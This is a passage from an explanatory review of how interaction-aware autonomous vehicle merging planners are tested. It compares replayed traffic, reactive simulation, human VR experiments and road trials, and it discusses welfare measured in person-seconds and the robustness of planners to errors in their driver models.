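Other driver models have also done badly when compared with people. *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (Siebinga, 2024) found that a model learned by inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind Sadigh's planner, generalised poorly to recorded driving on a German highway. The thesis recommends testing whether a model predicts which manoeuvre a driver chooses, and separately whether it predicts how the driver carries it out.

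A model can also match people on one measure and fail on another. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* tested two language models from 2025 on the Delft task. When Gemini 2.5 Pro drove both cars, the average gap was 3.84 metres, almost exactly the human figure of 3.85. But it crashed in 25% of trials, compared with 3% for people, and the averages leave out crashes. OpenAI's o3 never crashed but left gaps of more than 9 metres.

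### Testing the response as well as the forecast

Most traffic recordings can't confirm or refute a prediction about influence, because replayed cars don't react. If H held speed in the recording, the replayed H will drive into a vehicle that merges ahead. The replayed H will also make room wherever the recorded H did, even if the other vehicle does nothing to prompt it.

*AETHER* (2026), a test environment for driving software, compares replayed traffic, in which other cars repeat their recorded movements, with simulated drivers who can react. Under replay, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault, and nearly all of those happened when a recorded car rear-ended the planner's vehicle after it had left the original driver's path. With reactive drivers, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to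 9 in 656 paired runs. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that chance could explain. The four planners ranked in the same order under both conditions, so replay may still be good enough for comparing planners that don't rely on influencing other drivers.

A weakness of reactive simulation is that it needs a model of how other drivers react. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench4Merge*, criticise the rule-based traffic in most simulators for its lack of variety and instead use simulated drivers trained on large datasets, as does *nuPlan-R* (2025). But training on recordings doesn't ensure realistic reactions, because recordings contain few examples of what people do when a vehicle behaves unusually. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested how well simulated drivers matched recorded traffic and how well they reacted when the automated vehicle departed from the recording.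 The CATK model matched the recordings better than SMART, the network that Mustafa and colleagues and INTERACT use, but did slightly worse at reacting.

To measure influence, researchers have to change what the vehicle does while keeping the situation the same. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which people in virtual reality met three kinds of automated vehicle at an intersection: one that yielded, one that never did, and one that decided using a network trained on how human drivers treat each other. In the ramp case, researchers could have the vehicle move in on randomly chosen approaches and count how often H yields. This measures the probability with the $do$ operator directly, but it takes many trials. If H yields in 85 of 100, the true $p$ could easily be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.92, so it may still be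 below the threshold of 0.8.

Experiments with people can also detect losses that simulated drivers do not have. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) tested Sadigh's planner on 20 people in virtual reality. Participants merged, or stayed in the through lane while another car merged. They believed that the other participant always drove the other car, but the planner drove it in half of the trials.

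The planner did reasonably well on the usual measures. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in 400 between people, a difference that Scarì and colleagues did not find statistically significant but that is still a concern. Who went first was also broadly similar. But people spent longer watching the automated car, and fewer reported feeling safe when the merge ended. One wrote that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do". The headsets showed no rear-view mirrors, and most participants were students or researchers at Delft, so the size of the effect on a real road is unknown. In the ramp case, a fright equivalent to more than 3 person-seconds would cancel the gain from a successful merge.

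| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic | Whether forecasts match what people did, and whether the planner copes with real movements | How anyone responds to the vehicle |
| Reactive simulation | Everyone's delay and braking over thousands of runs, under a chosen driver model | Whether people respond as that model does |
| Simulator with people | Real responses, attention and fright from controlled starting positions | Behaviour in real danger, or delay far back in a queue |
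| Road trial | Real responses and real delay | The risk of rare crashes, unless the trial is enormous |

### What each person gained or lost

Once the driver model has passed these tests, the designer can measure welfare. This needs a baseline, such as the same approach with the vehicle waiting. In a simulator, the designer can start two runs from the same state and compare each person's result:

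$$\Delta W = \sum_i \bigl[u_i(\text{planner}) - u_i(\text{baseline})\bigr]$$

Each car's delay is the difference in when it reaches a point well past the merge. The sum should include cars behind F, and the run has to continue until any wave of braking has died out. In *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025), a merging vehicle jointly minimises the delay to traffic and the risk of a crash. A study could report both quantities as results even for a planner with a selfish objective.

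The designer should report the total and how it is divided between people. The figures below are for the ramp case with $p$ at 0.9, in person-seconds.

| | Average over all merges | When H refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's passenger | +4.6 | −8 |
| H | −2.1 | −3 |
| F | −1.0 | −1 |
| Total | +1.5 | −12 |

The average gain of 1.5 combines a gain for the passenger with losses for everyone else. A utilitarian will accept that, but will want to know whether robotaxi passengers always gain at the expense of the same commuters, because people who notice this may stop yielding.

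Small tests can't measure a gain of this size. The total is +3 person-seconds in nine merges out of ten and −12 in the tenth. With 20 runs, the margin of error is therefore about ±2 person-seconds, and the planner could appear to do harm. Reducing the margin to half a person-second takes about 300 runs. Mustafa and colleagues used 20 runs for each planner, which is normal in this field.

The risk of death is much harder to measure. An added risk of one in a billion is equivalent to losing 2.3 person-seconds, which is more than the average gain in the table, but a fleet would need about 3 billion merges without a death to show that the risk was below that level. Designers have to use substitutes such as the time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to hit each other at their current speeds. Converting a near miss into a probability of death requires another model, and the designer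 should report how much the total changes when that model changes.

### Two perfect success rates

Research on merging more often reports a success rate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, report a 100% success rate on 75 merges recorded on a German highway. They replaced each merging car with a virtual one that started at the same position and speed. A merge succeeded if the car joined the highway before the ramp ended and without a collision.

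This shows that the planner can find a usable gap in real traffic. But any room the recorded drivers made was for the person who originally merged, and in many cases the virtual car may simply have used it. The other cars' paths were fixed, so the test couldn't detect any delay or braking that the virtual car would have caused. Li and colleagues say that their planner does not predict how others will react to it, so its success is not evidence for a model of how the car influences other drivers. The planner's reward covers only avoiding collisions and merging quickly, although they suggest that a designer could add other drivers' travel time to reduce congestion. Even for collisions, no failures in 75 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 4%.

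*SMART-Merge Planner* (Mohammadnejad, D'sa and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100% success rate in two sets of simulations at Honda's research institute. A run succeeds if the vehicle merges within 100 seconds without hitting another car or touching the edge of the road. One set has 160 cases based on eight American on-ramps. The other has 50 cases with varying traffic density, in which other drivers barely yield.

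These simulated drivers could react, at least to a car in front of them, and the 50 cases are a fair test of whether the planner depends on other drivers yielding. The planner forecasts that they will hold their speed, which is nearly right for drivers who don't yield. It also tries to keep a safe distance from the car behind. But the results cover only how often the merging car succeeded, how long it took, and how sharply it accelerated, braked and steered. The simulation must have calculated the speeds of the cars behind it, so adding their delay and braking to the results should take little extra work.

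Those figures could change which version of the planner is best. Mohammadnejad and colleagues also tested a version with no incentive to merge early. It also succeeded in all 50 cases, but took 36.9 seconds on average instead of 29.3. The early merge therefore saves the passenger 7.6 seconds, but if it delays eight single-occupant cars by one second more each than the late merge does, it leaves people slightly worse off in total.

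### Running the planner with the wrong driver model

Many simulations control the other cars with the same driver model that the planner uses to predict them. Li and colleagues did this when they compared their planner with a leader-follower planner, so theirs only had to identify which version of its own model each driver followed. Such a test can reveal programming errors, but it doesn't show how the planner performs when its driver model is wrong.

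The designer should therefore also test the planner with drivers who yield more or less often than it expects. The table gives the expected total in the ramp case for three planners, each of which moves in if its own estimate of $p$ is above 0.8.

| True $p$ | Assumes H never yields | Assumes H always yields | Knows $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
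| Average | 0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

If the three kinds of approach are equally common, knowing $p$ gains 0.5 person-seconds per approach compared with always waiting, while assuming that everyone yields loses 1.5. A designer who can't predict yielding reasonably well would do better to have the vehicle wait.

Most planners are neither perfect nor completely wrong. Suppose that a planner's estimate is off by the same amount on every approach.

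| Error in the estimate of $p$ | Vehicle moves in when true $p$ is | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Too low by more than 0.1 | never | 0 |
| Within 0.1 either way | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Too high by 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 or 0.9 | 0 |
| Too high by more than 0.3 | 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 | −1.5 |

Welfare falls in steps as the error grows, and it falls much further when the model is overconfident than when it is underconfident. With a continuous range of drivers, welfare would fall smoothly, but overconfidence would still reduce it more as long as many drivers yield less than 80% of the time. The designer can also use the curve to decide how accurate the driver model needs to be. Here an error of less than 0.1 does not reduce welfare, so further accuracy would not improve this decision.

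A proper test has to run the whole planner, because a vehicle that notices early that H is refusing may lose less than the 12 person-seconds in the ramp table by backing out. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) does part of this. It varies how willing simulated drivers are to yield and reports 100% success in 200 merges, even when nobody yields willingly. Most merges took less than 9 seconds. This is good evidence that the planner can handle stubborn drivers, but a vehicle can also succeed by forcing an unwilling driver to brake. To detect that, the designer would also have to plot everyone's losses against the drivers' willingness to yield.

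The test should include errors other than a wrong $p$. A driver who reacts a second late, or does nothing until the gap is dangerously short, may yield as often as the planner predicts and still lose much more than it predicts.

### Measuring the effects of vehicles on the road

On the road, a company cannot replay an approach to see what would have happened if the vehicle had waited, so it needs another way to find the baseline. On some approaches, it could choose at random between moving in and waiting, then compare the delay and braking of the cars nearby. To limit the time lost, it could randomise only when the planner's estimate of $p$ is close to 0.8. Between 0.75 and 0.85, the wrong choice loses at most 0.75 person-seconds on average, if the risk of a crash is about the same either way. These are also the approaches where the company most needs to know whether the estimate is right.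 The vehicle's sensors would record H and F, but measuring delay further back would require roadside cameras or detectors.

People may also behave differently around a vehicle they recognise as automated. Scarì and colleagues cite field and simulator experiments in which drivers tended to follow automated vehicles more closely or accept shorter gaps near them. A trial with unmarked cars could therefore give a different $p$ from one with conspicuous robotaxis, and $p$ may change again as people get used to the vehicles.

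Regulators could ask for these measurements. According to Scarì and colleagues, existing rules and safety standards focus on avoiding collisions, accident rates and obeying traffic law, and leave out the mental effort that automated vehicles demand of other drivers. They suggest including such effects in certification. A merge that makes ten drivers brake without a collision may not appear in accident rates. To judge whether a fleet merges well, a regulator would need to know how many times its vehicles moved in, waited and aborted, how hard the drivers behind them braked, and how much time those drivers lost.
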